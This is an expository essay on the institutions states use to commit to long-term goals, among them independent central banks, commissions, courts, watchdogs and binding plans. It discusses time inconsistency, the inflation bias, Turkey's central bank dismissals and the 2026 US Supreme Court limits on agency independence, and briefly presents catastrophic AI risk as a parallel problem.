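# How states commit to long-term goals: independent agencies, commissions, courts and binding plans, and what they offer for catastrophic AI risk

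## Why governments neglect the distant future, and two ways to bind them

Many public policies require money or lose votes now but bring benefits only decades later. Examples include cutting greenhouse gas emissions, preparing for disasters, funding early schooling and holding down public debt. Governments have strong reasons to delay such policies. A state's time horizon is how far ahead its government looks when weighing costs and benefits. Political scientists call it short-termism when that horizon is too short for the problem.

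States have built institutions to help governments plan further ahead. Some take a decision away from politicians, as when an independent central bank sets interest rates instead of the finance minister. Others leave politicians in charge but make it harder for them to break a long-term rule, as a legal cap on a country's emissions does.

Catastrophic AI risk, the risk of large-scale harm from advanced artificial intelligence through misuse, accident or loss of human control, raises the same difficulty. Precautions take resources today, but the harm they prevent may fall in a later government's term, and nobody will see that harm if the precautions work. Leader turnover, the replacement of a head of government or ruling party, matters because a new leader can drop the last one's precautions before the danger arrives.

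### Motives, knowledge and institutions

*Intergenerational Justice and Institutions for the Long Term*, a research review by the political philosopher Iñigo González-Ricoy, sorts the causes of short-termism into motives, knowledge and institutions.

The familiar explanation is that voters like benefits that come soon and politicians want to stay in office. The political theorist Simon Caney gives an example in *Democratic Reform, Intergenerational Justice and the Challenges of the Long-Term*. In 1981 David Stockman, Ronald Reagan's budget director, was asked about the long-term funding of Social Security, the American public pension scheme. He reportedly saw no point in spending "a lot of political capital on some other guy's problem in 2010". Stockman knew about the problem but had no incentive to address it. Children and the unborn, who have the most at stake in such decisions, cannot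 give politicians that incentive because they cannot vote.

Well-meaning governments can also misjudge the future. Distant harms are uncertain and abstract, and it is easier to remember the recent past than to forecast. In *Longtermist Institutional Reform*, John and MacAskill suggest that officials responding to COVID-19 may have assumed that it resembled SARS and MERS, two earlier coronavirus diseases, when they could have used its own rate of spread and fatality rate.

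It is not always easy to tell whether governments neglect the future because they lack knowledge or because they lack motivation. González-Ricoy cites a 2003 study by Shane Frederick in which people seemed to value future lives less than present ones. Most of the difference came from doubt about whether the future people would exist or whether the investment would ever reach them, and the difference disappeared once Frederick controlled for that doubt. John and MacAskill, by contrast, report broad agreement that political actors have a pure time preference, meaning they want a benefit sooner simply because it is sooner. If Frederick is right, making promises more believable would achieve much of what might otherwise seem to require changing people's values.

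Institutional procedures can also lead even a well-informed and well-meaning government to neglect the future. John and MacAskill note that official estimates of what a law will cost or save usually cover between a few years and a decade. James Heckman and colleagues, whose figures González-Ricoy quotes, estimate that a dollar spent on preschool for disadvantaged African-American children yields $12.20 in long-run social gains, even after discounting at 5 per cent a year. A child who enters the programme at four is fourteen when a ten-year estimate ends, so the estimate leaves out any gains from the child's adult life. Other institutional problems include weak or corrupt administrations, and investments that pay off only if several governments in a row keep funding them.

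Short-termism is not always wrong. If later generations will be richer, it can be fair to leave them some of the costs. González-Ricoy considers it wrong when it wastes resources, as in the preschool case, or when it breaches a duty to later generations. What that duty requires is disputed. He thinks we owe equality to children already alive, but owe the unborn only conditions in which they can meet their basic needs.

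Elections cannot fully explain why governments neglect the distant future, because democracies differ widely in how much debt they accumulate, how much they invest in education and how well they look after their forests. González-Ricoy attributes part of this difference to arrangements that serve other purposes, such as proportional voting, open government, a capable civil service and low corruption. He calls these "future-beneficial" and separates them from "future-focused" institutions, whose main purpose is to make governments plan further ahead, such as central banks, climate committees and commissioners for future generations. How well a future-focused institution works depends in part on the future-beneficial conditions around it, so a design that succeeds in one country may fail in another where those conditions are weaker.

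### Ulysses and the flood plain

In Homer, Ulysses wants to hear the Sirens, whose song draws sailors onto the rocks. He has his crew tie him to the mast and plug their own ears with wax, because he knows he will want to steer towards the singing once he hears it. In *Ulysses goes to Washington*, a paper for the think tank the Brookings Institution, Reeves (2015) uses the mast as a model for what he calls policy commitment devices, arrangements by which politicians commit themselves and their successors to a course of action.

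The problem Ulysses solved is called time inconsistency. A plan that is best when a government makes it becomes unattractive to that government or a later one when the time comes to carry it out. Temptation can cause this, but the economists Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott (1977), in *Rules Rather than Discretion*, described another cause that involves no weakness of will.

Suppose society is better off if nobody builds houses on a certain flood plain. The government announces that it will not pay for dams and levees there. If people believe the announcement, they stay away and the plan works. But once houses stand on the plain, protecting them is worth the expense, and a sensible government will do it. People can work this out in advance, so they build anyway, and the government then pays for the dams and levees. The government has taken the best action available at each step, yet the result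 is worse than the original plan.

Kydland and Prescott say the failure is "not due to myopia", because the policymaker in their model weighs the entire future. It arises because nothing makes later policymakers consider how the expectation of their choices affects what people do now. In explaining the economics prize the two men shared, the Nobel Prize (2004) committee identified time inconsistency as their article's key insight. The article also applied this reasoning to inflation, which became a standard argument for independent central banks.

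Buol and Vaughan (2003), in *Rules vs. Discretion*, an article for the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, illustrate the same problem with disaster relief. Officials vow to give flood victims nothing, then pay in full once news coverage shows the flooded homes. A binding rule would make that kind of vow believable, and it could still provide some relief, such as a fixed 10 per cent of a damaged home's value, wherever the home stands. Buol and Vaughan also acknowledge that an official known for keeping his word could help the victims of a once-in-a-millennium flood without setting off a wave of new building in flood-prone areas.

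A more patient leader would cure ordinary short-termism but not time inconsistency, because she cannot make promises for her successors, and everybody knows it. Kydland and Prescott point out that a change of administration immediately changes people's expectations, and so what they do today. A company that expects the next government to scrap a carbon tax has good reason not to buy cleaner machinery now. John and MacAskill add that voters who doubt that future governments will keep a long-term policy will oppose it.

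Unlike Ulysses, who could not untie himself from the mast, a government can repeal the laws it makes. In the terms that Reeves borrows, a government can never enter an "imperative" commitment, which has no legal way out. It can only enter a "reputational" one, which it can break if it accepts the political damage. A commitment device can only increase that damage.

### Insulating and constraining devices

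Researchers divide commitment devices by how they deter politicians from abandoning long-term goals. An insulating device takes a decision, or the monitoring of it, away from elected or ruling politicians. A constraining device is a rule, target or duty that leaves politicians in charge but attaches consequences to departing from it.

Insulating devices differ in how much power they hold. Agencies make binding decisions, as when a central bank sets the interest rate or a constitutional court strikes down a statute. Watchdogs, including most commissioners for future generations, only advise, monitor and report. Some commissioners had more power, though. Israel's could delay a bill, and Hungary's could suspend administrative orders.

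González-Ricoy questions whether officials who never face voters will care more about the future than officials who do. Independence removes one pressure towards the short term but gives officials no motive to plan for the long term, and we can't infer an official's goals from their expertise. He cites research in which central bankers and judges seem no less partisan than ordinary citizens. If an independent body is far-sighted, that has to come largely from its mandate, the legal statement of its purpose.

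Constraining devices vary in legal strength. A constitutional provision outranks ordinary statutes, takes more than a simple majority to amend, and often lets courts overturn decisions that breach it. A target in an ordinary statute has none of these protections. It relies on the press and the opposition, who can spot a breach and hold the government accountable if the rule is clear and has near-term milestones. Reeves lists features that help, including a fixed date, support from more than one party and an independent body to track progress. But he notes that most nations suspended their fiscal rules during the economic crises before he wrote.

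Reeves and González-Ricoy disagree about which kind of device is stronger. Reeves ranks independent institutions first, public goals second and formal advice last. González-Ricoy thinks constraining devices are generally better placed. This is partly because citizens can check a rule more easily than they can guess the motives of an unelected board, a difference that also appears in survey experiments on public support. Reeves is judging how firmly a device takes a decision out of day-to-day politics, which an agency does best. González-Ricoy also considers whether the decision will then favour the future, which independence alone does not guarantee.

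The main devices fit into the scheme as follows.

| Device | Kind | How it works |
|---|---|---|
| Independent central banks | Insulating: agency | Officials set interest rates without ministers' approval |
| Independent commissions in the United States | Insulating: agency | Congress gave regulation to commissioners whom it meant to shield from dismissal at will |
| UK Climate Change Committee | Insulating: watchdog | Experts advise on emissions and report on progress |
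| UK carbon budgets | Constraining: statute | The law caps total emissions over each five-year period |
| Future-generations commissioners in Israel, Hungary and Wales | Insulating: watchdog | An official speaks for people too young to vote or not yet born |
| Court-enforced duties to future generations | Constraining: constitution or other law | Judges hold governments to a legal duty |
| Binding targets in China's five-year plans | Constraining: plan | Named officials answer to their superiors for the result |

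Courts belong partly to both kinds, since the duty constrains politicians while the judges who apply it are themselves an insulated agency. China has no competitive national elections in which voters could punish a missed target, so the penalty falls on an official's career.

### Three tests, and two kinds of success

Three questions apply to every one of these devices. Does it change decisions? Does it survive a new leader? Is it legitimate?

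The test of changed decisions is to compare what the government did with what it would have done without the device, and to count the money and public attention the device took from other uses. González-Ricoy adds that one institution can crowd out others, so it makes little sense to judge any of them alone.

He treats survival as part of effectiveness, but it deserves a separate test because long-term investments have to outlast several elections. A body that a new government soon abolishes may do less good than no body at all, since others may already have spent money on plans that depended on it. Watchdogs are especially vulnerable because an ordinary statute usually creates them and the people they mainly represent cannot vote. Caney records that Britain's Sustainable Development Commission opened in 2000 and closed on 31 March 2011. A body can also keep its name and lose its powers,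 so the test must cover what the body can still do.

Legitimacy concerns how a commitment device distributes power. Officials who speak for the unborn answer to nobody who can correct them, and González-Ricoy quotes the philosopher Anja Karnein's warning that they may find this role a convenient way to avoid their duties to the living. A narrow mandate and parliamentary control of the budget reduce this danger, but they also reduce the independence the body was created to have. Reeves credits the economist Alice Rivlin with the rule of thumb that elected politicians should decide contested questions, and that commitment devices should be considered only where there is broad agreement on the long-term aim. González-Ricoy points out that existing institutions also need justifying, since they let the living impose burdens on people who have no say.

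The test of changed decisions does not distinguish between keeping a subject in front of ministers and the press and forcing somebody to act. This difference is important for watchdogs. The US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment produced 750 studies between 1972 and 1995. In a 1990 survey that John and MacAskill cite, 91 per cent of congressional staff rated its reports useful or very useful. It kept long-range technical questions in front of legislators for two decades, but it could not compel anyone to act, and Congress eventually abolished it.

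In 1988 Congress set up a commission on closing military bases. Everyone agreed that the country had too many bases, but no member wanted to lose the one at home. The commission could only recommend closures, but by law, as Reeves describes it, they went ahead by default unless Congress rejected the whole list within 45 days. A default may also never take effect. Reeves describes a board that the Affordable Care Act of 2010 created to restrain spending on Medicare, the public health insurance for older Americans. Its default would apply only if spending grew faster than a set rate. Spending stayed below that rate, and in 2015 the board had no members.

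### May one generation bind the next?

Whatever makes any of these devices hard for a short-sighted successor to undo also makes it hard for a wise one to correct. A two-thirds majority requirement, for example, obstructs both, because no voting procedure can distinguish good reasons for change from bad ones.

The dilemma takes a different form in each kind of device. A fixed rule gives certainty but copes badly with new information, while an insulated body can adapt, which makes it less predictable. González-Ricoy reports a partial solution that Steffen Brunner and colleagues proposed for carbon policy. Drafters can write the rule so that it changes in response to certain outside facts that the government cannot easily manipulate, such as new findings in climate science. This helps where drafters can name the relevant facts beforehand, but they cannot foresee every contingency, and a longer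 horizon brings more of them.

The practical dilemma also raises the question of whether one generation has the right to bind later ones. The classic discussion is an exchange between two American founders. In his *Letter from Thomas Jefferson to James Madison* (1789), Jefferson held that the earth belongs to the living and that the dead have no rights over it. He used the mortality tables of the French naturalist Buffon to estimate the length of a generation, calculating that half of the adults alive at any moment will be dead in 18 years and 8 months, which he rounded to 19 years. He concluded that every public debt, law and constitution lapses after that term, and that anyone who enforces it longer does so by force and not by right.

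Jefferson anticipated the objection that later generations can always repeal a law they dislike. He answered that repeal has to overcome unequal representation, factions, bribery and procedural checks, whereas a law with an expiry date lapses without anyone having to defeat it. The base-closing commission relied on the same point, that it matters a great deal what happens by default when nobody manages to act.

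Others in the period shared this worry. González-Ricoy names the French philosopher Condorcet alongside Jefferson, and the National Convention stated in its 1793 *Declaration of the Rights of Man and Citizen* that one generation cannot subject later ones to its laws. The declaration was part of a constitution that French voters ratified but the state never put into operation.

Madison replied in February 1790, in *James Madison to Thomas Jefferson*, that the living inherit improvements as well as bare earth, and that those who enjoy the improvements take on the obligations that came with them. Some debts are incurred mainly to benefit later generations, he wrote, and a debt for repelling an invader may need more than 19 years to repay. If all laws lapsed on a schedule, property rights would lapse with them, and those who wanted the old rules back would struggle violently each time with those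 who wanted new ones. He preferred to treat people who do not object to an inherited law as having tacitly accepted it. He still valued Jefferson's principle as a curb on unjust burdens, and asked only that the living owe no more than their predecessors had advanced to them.

Madison's reply is the stronger argument when a device protects the future, since such devices are meant to limit the burdens that Jefferson complained of. Its weak point is tacit assent, because if repeal is as hard as Jefferson said, silence does not prove agreement. To narrow the problem, González-Ricoy suggests that a constitution should entrench only the protection of basic needs, which are unlikely to change, and should state it as a general principle that later generations can interpret for themselves. Jefferson left room for something similar. In an 1824 letter to John Cartwright, he repeated that a new majority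 may change its predecessors' laws and institutions, and exempted only "the inherent and unalienable rights of man".

González-Ricoy concedes that none of this removes the objection entirely, because people who want to amend an entrenched rule will still find it hard. The objection is strongest against constitutional duties and has little force against a commissioner or target that the next parliament can abolish by a simple majority. Those weaker devices are also the least likely to survive.

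## Independent central banks

A central bank is the public institution that controls a country's money, mainly by setting the short-term interest rate at which commercial banks borrow. It is independent when ministers cannot tell it what rate to set. Reeves notes that most countries now delegate this power.

The case for delegating monetary policy grew out of the inflation of the 1970s. Consumer prices in eighteen industrial countries rose by an average of 3.5 per cent a year in the 1960s and 9.7 per cent a year in the 1970s, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Central Bank Independence and Economic Performance*, a 2007 survey for the US Congress. These countries faced the same two jumps in the price of oil, but in the 1970s prices rose by 4.9 per cent a year in Germany and 12.6 per cent in the United Kingdom. Governments kept promising to bring inflation down, and economists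 wanted to know why so many failed.

### The inflation bias

Kydland and Prescott explained the failure with the same reasoning they had applied to the flood plain. Robert Barro and David Gordon developed Kydland and Prescott's example into a full theory of how governments behave in *A Positive Theory of Monetary Policy in a Natural-Rate Model* (1981), which a journal published in 1983. Both pairs wrote about unemployment, but the argument is easier to follow with output, which moves the opposite way.

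Workers and firms agree on wages in advance, allowing for the inflation they expect. If prices then rise faster than expected, wages buy less, labour becomes cheaper for employers, and output rises above its normal level. Inflation that matches expectations leaves output unchanged because wages already allow for it.

The government dislikes inflation, but it also wants more output than the economy normally produces. Barro and Gordon offer a respectable reason for this. Income taxes and unemployment benefits discourage some work that would be worth doing, so normal output is too low. The government therefore tries to minimise a cost made up of both aims:

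cost = π² + w × (g − a × (π − πᵉ))²

Here π is inflation and πᵉ is the inflation people expected when they set wages. The desired gap, g, is how far the government would like output to exceed its normal level. The output response, a, is the extra output from one point of surprise inflation. The weight, w, is how much the government cares about output compared with inflation. Because both terms are squared, one large miss counts for more than several small ones with the same total.

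People set wages before the government chooses inflation, so the government takes πᵉ as given. It raises inflation until the harm from a little more inflation equals the benefit from a little more output, which happens when

π = w × a × (g − a × (π − πᵉ))

The public can do this calculation too, and expects the inflation that the government will want to choose. Expected and actual inflation are then equal, the surprise term drops out, and

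π = w × a × g

Inflation equals the weight times the output response times the desired gap, and output has not moved.

Suppose the weight is 1, the response is 1 and the government wants output 4 per cent above normal. If people expected no inflation and the government delivered none, its loss would be 16, the square of the missing 4 points. Creating 2 per cent inflation instead would raise output by 2 points and cut the loss to 8, so nobody believes a promise of zero. If people expect 2 per cent, the government's best choice is 3, and if they expect 3, it is 3.5. The government's best choice matches what people expect only at 4 per cent. Its loss is then 16 from inflation and 16 from the missing output, or 32 in total, twice the loss under a binding promise of zero inflation. Economists call this 4 per cent inflation, which does not raise output, the inflation bias.

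As on the flood plain, the government wants what the public wants and still ends up with a worse result. The formula also implies that policymakers who care a great deal about unemployment end up with just as much of it as those who care little, and with more inflation. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott's Contribution to Dynamic Macroeconomics* (2004) calls this implication striking.

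A government that deals with the same public year after year may reduce the problem by building a reputation for low inflation. Barro and Gordon (1983), in *Rules, Discretion and Reputation in a Model of Monetary Policy*, worked out an example in which inflation settles between the rate under the ideal rule and the higher rate under discretion. It is closer to the discretionary rate when the policymaker discounts the future heavily. Reputation therefore gives the least help to governments with the shortest time horizons, even though they have the greatest need for it.

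### A banker who dislikes inflation more than the public does

Kydland and Prescott suggested rules that legislators could change only after a delay. As the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences explains, such rules have to be simple, so they cope badly with shocks.

The economist Kenneth Rogoff proposed relying on the choice of central banker instead of a rule. In *The Optimal Degree of Commitment to an Intermediate Monetary Target*, Rogoff (1985) showed that society can gain by appointing a central banker who cares more about inflation, relative to employment, than society does. Economists call such a person a conservative central banker. If the banker's weight on output is 0.25 instead of 1, the formula gives inflation of 0.25 × 1 × 4, or 1 per cent, and output is unchanged. The public's loss, calculated with its own weight of 1, falls from 32 to 17.

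The drawback of this arrangement appears when a shock hits the economy. If an oil shock, for example, would cut output by 2 points, a policymaker can reduce the loss by letting inflation run above what people expected, but one who cares little about output will reduce it less. The table shows this effect using the same numbers. The last column assumes that good shocks of 2 points are as common as bad ones, and uses the public's weight throughout.

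| Who decides | Weight on output | Average inflation | Inflation in a bad shock | Output lost in a bad shock | Average cost to the public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government | 1 | 4% | 5% | 1 point | 34 |
| Conservative banker | 0.25 | 1% | 1.4% | 1.6 points | 19.7 |
| Banker who ignores output | 0 | 0% | 0% | 2 points | 20 |

The conservative banker does best here, slightly ahead of the banker who ignores output. Rogoff proved that, in general, the ideal banker gives inflation a large but finite weight. The conservative banker's advantage over the government also depends on the size of the shocks. If shocks were typically 10 points, the government's average loss would be 82 and the conservative banker's 85, so society would do better to leave the decision to the government.

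Rogoff recalls that some referees of his paper thought central bank independence meant little, because a government could remove it whenever it liked. He answered that an independent bank puts frictions and barriers in the way of interference, and that these may be enough, which makes independence a reputational commitment.

The theory also assumes that politicians will pick the right banker. Dziuda and Pflueger (2026) instead let a government choose the banker's weight on inflation to maximise its own chances of re-election. In an earlier version of the paper, Dziuda and Pflueger (2021) found that governments prefer a central bank more averse to inflation than is best for society. Voters in their model judge a government's competence from unemployment, and strict inflation targeting lets weaker governments win re-election. If they are right, politicians favour delegation partly for reasons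 unrelated to the long term.

### How a law makes a bank independent

Several ordinary legal provisions combine to protect a central bank. Long terms let governors outlast the government that appointed them, and staggered terms stop one leader from replacing a whole board at once. The seven governors of the US Federal Reserve serve 14-year terms, one of which ends every two years. Removal protection means that officials can be dismissed only for stated causes. This safeguard was at issue in *Trump v. Cook*, which followed President Trump's attempt to dismiss a Federal Reserve governor in 2025. A bank funded by income from its own assets does not have to ask the legislature for money. A ban on lending to the government keeps ministers from covering a deficit with newly created money. A narrow mandate, usually price stability, gives officials a clear goal and a legal basis for refusing when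 ministers want something else.

Researchers score these provisions to compare countries. The best-known index, by Alex Cukierman, Steven Webb and Bilin Neyapti (1992), codes 16 features of central bank law and gives each bank a total between 0 and 1. According to the Congressional Research Service, the features fall into four groups: the governor's appointment, term and dismissal; who has the final say over policy; how much priority the law gives price stability; and the limits on lending to government. Over the decades the index originally covered, Germany scored 0.69, Switzerland 0.64, the United States 0.48, the United Kingdom 0.27 and Belgium 0.17. The United States lost points for the chairman's relatively short term, the Federal Reserve's several goals, and what the coders read as the president's power to dismiss the chairman without conditions.

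Newer indices cover more countries. Ana Carolina Garriga (2016) coded the same 16 features for 182 countries between 1970 and 2012. Davide Romelli (2022) coded 42 features for 154 countries between 1972 and 2017, adding some such as the bank's finances and its duty to report. Both indices follow countries year by year, so they show when a country changed its law, which the early cross-country averages could not.

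A weakness of all these indices is that they measure statutes and not behaviour. Cukierman warned that independence also depends on customs and personalities that outsiders cannot observe. He and his colleagues therefore added a cruder measure, how often governors lose or leave their posts. The legal score is a better guide to inflation in industrial countries, where governors seldom change, but they found that turnover was the better guide in developing countries.

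### Does independence lower inflation?

The classic study is *Central Bank Independence and Macroeconomic Performance* (Alesina and Summers, 1993). It averaged two earlier indices to score the independence of central banks in sixteen rich countries, then plotted the scores against economic results from 1955 to 1988. Countries with more independent banks had lower and steadier inflation, but independence had no visible relation to growth, unemployment or real interest rates. This is what the theory predicts, since surprise inflation does not raise output permanently and giving it up should therefore not lower it.

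In figures that the Congressional Research Service collected, countries with more independent central banks tended to have lower inflation. Germany and Switzerland, which had the two most independent banks, had inflation of about 5 per cent a year in the 1970s, roughly half the average for the group. There were exceptions: Greece, which scored 0.55 for independence, had inflation of 20.1 per cent a year in the 1980s, while Japan, which scored 0.18, had 2.5 per cent.

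Alesina and Summers relied on scatter diagrams and did not control for other influences. When Jeffrey Fuhrer (1997) added controls, using their countries and their index, the link between independence and inflation was no longer statistically significant. Jose Campillo and Jeffrey Miron (1997) also added controls, but looked only at 1973 to 1994, and found that independence had a large effect on inflation among eighteen high-income countries. The choice of years matters because most rich countries tied their currencies to the dollar until the early 1970s, which left their central banks little freedom. Vittorio Grilli, Donato Masciandaro and Guido Tabellini (1991) found that independence did not reliably explain inflation in the 1950s or 1960s, but accounted for between two-thirds and three-quarters of the differences between countries in the 1970s and 1980s.

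Cukierman, Webb and Neyapti split their index of independence into its components and found that, among industrial countries, only the limits on lending to government made a significant difference. The provisions on appointing governors, forming policy and setting objectives did not. Guy Debelle and Stanley Fischer reached a similar result with a different index. The Congressional Research Service complains that researchers tend to neglect this finding. These results suggest that the best-supported element of central bank independence is itself a constraining device, a plain prohibition that anyone can check, and that insulating the governor from politicians adds less than the theory implies. But the finding comes from rich democracies, where politicians rarely dismissed governors, so it is weak evidence about what happens when they do.

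The most serious objection is that independence may not be what causes low inflation. The economist Adam Posen argued in the 1990s that countries have low inflation when powerful groups, above all the financial sector, want it and can press for it. These groups also favour independent central banks, so their influence would explain both the statute and the low inflation. When Posen controlled for a measure of the financial sector's opposition to inflation, independence no longer explained the differences in inflation between countries. On this view, a country that copied the German law would gain little unless its public opposed inflation as Germany's does.

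Panel studies, which follow the same countries over time, answer part of this objection, because a constant national aversion to inflation cannot explain why inflation falls after a change in the law. Garriga and Cesar Rodriguez (2020) studied 118 developing countries between 1980 and 2013 and found that greater legal independence was associated with lower inflation, with a stronger effect in democracies. Panel studies still cannot rule out that a country turned against inflation first, and then changed both its law and its spending. The same doubt applies to the wave of reforms in the 1990s. Average inflation in the eighteen industrial countries fell from 8.1 per cent a year in the 1980s to 2.2 per cent between 2000 and 2006. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences credits the reforms with part of that fall, but calls them only "arguably" important.

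Posen also doubted that independence makes it less painful to bring inflation down. People who trust the bank adjust their expectations faster, which helps. But they also feel safe signing long contracts at fixed prices, and those contracts slow the adjustment.

### When politicians replace the governor

A statute protects a central bank only if politicians obey it when they would rather not. Cukierman and Webb (1995) tested this by calculating the share of each country's political transitions that were followed by a new central bank governor within six months. They called this share the bank's political vulnerability. It was higher in developing countries than in industrial ones, and countries with more vulnerable banks tended to have higher inflation.

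Politicians can also put pressure on a governor without dismissing them. Carola Binder (2018) used written accounts of events to identify political pressure on central banks around the world. On average, about one bank in ten was under pressure at any time, and pressure was associated with higher and more persistent inflation. Causation may run both ways, because high inflation gives politicians more reason to clash with a central bank.

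In Turkey, President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan dismissed three central bank governors in under two years. After a financial crisis in 2001, parliament had made price stability the bank's primary objective and left the choice of means to the bank. When the country moved to an executive presidency in July 2018, Erdoğan took control of the governor's appointment by decree. He believed that high interest rates cause inflation, while the usual view is that they reduce it.

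Governor Murat Çetinkaya had raised the bank's main rate to 24 per cent in September 2018 and kept it there. Erdoğan dismissed him on 6 July 2019, before his term ended, and complained that he had refused to cut it. The next governor, Murat Uysal, cut the rate to 8.25 per cent by May 2020, while the lira lost value. Erdoğan dismissed him too, on 7 November 2020, and appointed a former finance minister, Naci Ağbal, who raised the rate to 19 per cent in four months. On 20 March 2021, two days after the last increase, Erdoğan dismissed Ağbal. When markets opened the following Monday, the lira fell by as much as 15 per cent against the dollar.

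Şahap Kavcıoğlu, a former member of parliament for the ruling party, took over the bank. He began cutting interest rates in September 2021, with inflation near 20 per cent. In October Erdoğan removed three more members of the rate-setting committee. The table shows the bank's main interest rate and official annual inflation at each stage.

| Date | Main interest rate | Annual inflation | What happened |
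|---|---|---|---|
| July 2019 | 24% | 15.7% (June) | Çetinkaya dismissed |
| November 2020 | 10.25% | 11.9% (October) | Uysal dismissed |
| March 2021 | 19% | 15.6% (February) | Ağbal dismissed |
| December 2021 | 14% | 36.1% | Fourth cut under Kavcıoğlu |
| October 2022 | 10.5% | 85.5% | Inflation at its peak |
| June 2023 | 15% | 38.2% | New governor starts to raise rates |
| December 2024 | 47.5% | 44.4% | Inflation falling again |

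The cuts do not explain all of this. Russia's invasion of Ukraine raised energy prices everywhere in 2022, but inflation in the euro area was 10.6 per cent in the month when Turkey's reached 85.5. Turkey's official figure may be too low. ENAG, a group of Turkish academics, independently estimated inflation for the same month at about 185 per cent. Erdoğan replaced the head of the statistical institute in January 2022, weeks after it reported inflation of 36 per cent.

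Reeves wrote in 2015 that, to his knowledge, no government had ever taken an independent central bank back under its control. He thought the damage to market confidence and borrowing costs would deter governments except in extreme circumstances, though he noted that Hungary's bank had lost some of its independence. This risk did not deter Turkey's president, Erdoğan. The dollar rose from under 6 lira in July 2019 to more than 18 in late 2022. From December 2021 the state also offered to compensate savers who kept their money in lira if the currency fell further, which delayed some of the consequences at public expense. Erdoğan reversed course only after winning re-election in May 2023. His new governor, Hafize Gaye Erkan, raised the rate from 8.5 to 45 per cent by January 2024, and her successor, Fatih Karahan, raised it to 50 per cent that March. Even after these increases, inflation climbed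 to 75 per cent in May 2024 before it began a steady fall.

Throughout these years the statute named price stability as the bank's main objective, so a legal index would have missed most of the change. Cukierman and Webb's measure would also have missed it, because it counts governors who leave after a change of leader, and Turkey had the same leader throughout. A central bank needs protection from the current leader as much as from the next one.

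### Why interest rates suit delegation, and who sets the goal

Alan Blinder, a former vice-chair of the Federal Reserve whom Reeves quotes, gave three reasons for independence. Monetary policy is technical, its effects take a long time to arrive, and the pain of fighting inflation comes well before the benefit. Much long-term policy has the same features, but monetary policy is easier for outsiders to judge. Statisticians publish one inflation figure every month, and nearly everyone agrees on which direction is bad. A mistake shows up within a year or two, while many of those who made it are still in office. Investors can react within hours of a suspicious dismissal by selling the currency or demanding a higher interest rate on government debt, as they did in March 2021.

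The government sets the Bank of England's inflation target, at present 2 per cent. If inflation is more than one percentage point above or below the target, the governor must write an open letter to the finance minister explaining why and saying what the bank will do. The same published figure constrains both a minister who wants to interfere and a governor who is failing.

Delegation still lets unelected officials make borrowing more expensive and put people out of work. The usual reply uses a distinction that *How Independent Should a Central Bank Be?* (Debelle and Fischer, 1994) makes between goal independence and instrument independence. A bank with goal independence chooses its own goals, while a bank with instrument independence chooses only how to pursue a goal that elected politicians have set. The Bank of England has instrument independence. The legislature therefore remains responsible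 for the choice of values and relies on officials for skill and patience.

The reply is good but incomplete, because means and ends cannot be fully separated. After an oil shock, a bank with a 2 per cent target still has to decide whether to return to it in one year or three, and the faster route puts more people out of work. In the model above, that decision depends on the weight given to output, which an inflation target alone does not fix. Susanne Lohmann (1992), whose work Debelle and Fischer cite, extended Rogoff's design by letting the government overrule the conservative banker, but only if it accepts a penalty. The banker knows this and responds more than proportionately to large shocks, which helps the public in the emergencies where strictness would do the most harm. Elected politicians keep the final say but have a reason to use it rarely. The design depends on the penalty being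 real, and in Turkey the president could overrule a governor by signing a decree.

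## The United States Supreme Court's 2026 limits on independent agencies

For ninety years American presidents faced a firmer obstacle to dismissing agency heads than Turkey's presidents did, because Congress had protected the heads of many agencies from removal and the Supreme Court had upheld that protection in 1935. On 29 June 2026 the Court overruled that decision by six votes to three. The same day, it voted five to four to keep a governor of the Federal Reserve in her post.

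### How Congress insulated the commissions

The independent agency model dates from 1887, when Congress created the Interstate Commerce Commission to regulate the railroads. It had five commissioners, and the president could remove them only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". Congress gave similar protection to the Federal Reserve Board in 1913. A year later it used the 1887 wording for the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair competition and the deception of consumers. According to the record of the 1914 debate, the purpose was "a continuous policy" that would not change with the president.

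The FTC has five commissioners, so no single appointee controls it. They serve staggered seven-year terms, and no more than three may belong to the same party. About three terms expire during a president's four years in office, so a new president could normally gain a majority, but only gradually and with members of the other party still present. Turnover is slower at the Federal Reserve, where governors serve 14-year terms.

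The other safeguards depended on removal protection. Justice Sonia Sotomayor, dissenting in *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), points out that without it a president could get around the party limit by dismissing every member of the other party. The president could also cut long terms short and even reduce a commission to its chair. Even with this protection, commissioners were never fully independent. The president chose the chair and influenced the budget, and Sotomayor accepts that the FTC's priorities shifted with each administration from Bush to Biden.

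### The 1935 decision

Woodrow Wilson dismissed a postmaster without the Senate consent that a statute required. In *Myers v. United States* (1926), the Court upheld the dismissal and ruled that the president may dismiss executive officers at will. Franklin Roosevelt therefore had reason to think he was acting within his powers when he dismissed William Humphrey, a conservative FTC commissioner, without giving a cause. Humphrey died soon afterwards, and his executor sued for the unpaid salary. In *Humphrey's Executor v. United States* (1935), the Court ruled unanimously against Roosevelt.

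Justice George Sutherland, who wrote the opinion, accepted that the president could remove purely executive officers, but he did not think the FTC's members were in that group. He called their work "quasi-legislative" and "quasi-judicial" because they filled in the details of a general law, reported to Congress, advised courts on antitrust remedies and heard charges against companies. In his view they exercised "no part of the executive power", and so answered to Congress and the courts. He also argued that nobody can expect an official who serves at another person's pleasure to stay independent of that person.

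Congress took the decision as permission to protect agency members from removal. Within weeks the House of Representatives added removal protection to the bill creating the National Labor Relations Board, which rules on disputes between employers and unions. Congress reaffirmed the protection of Federal Reserve governors the same year, and dozens of similar bodies followed.

Justice Neil Gorsuch, who joined the 2026 majority and wrote separately, doubts that independent agencies were ever the neutral panels of experts their advocates promised. Humphrey was a former congressman who had lost a Senate race and had close ties to lumber companies that an FTC investigation had embarrassed. His career supports González-Ricoy's warning that independence alone does not make officials far-sighted. Removal protection made Humphrey harder to dismiss, but it did not affect why a president chose him.

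### The dismissals of 2025

President Trump began to test the 1935 decision within days of returning to office in January 2025. He dismissed Gwynne Wilcox from the National Labor Relations Board, which left the board with two of the three members it needs to decide cases. In February he dismissed Cathy Harris from the Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears federal employees' appeals against dismissal.

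The same month, he signed Executive Order 14215, which extended White House review of major regulations to many independent agencies. For decades, this review had covered only ordinary executive agencies. The order also required the agencies' staff to follow the president's and the attorney general's reading of the law. It exempted the Federal Reserve's monetary policy but not its supervision of banks.

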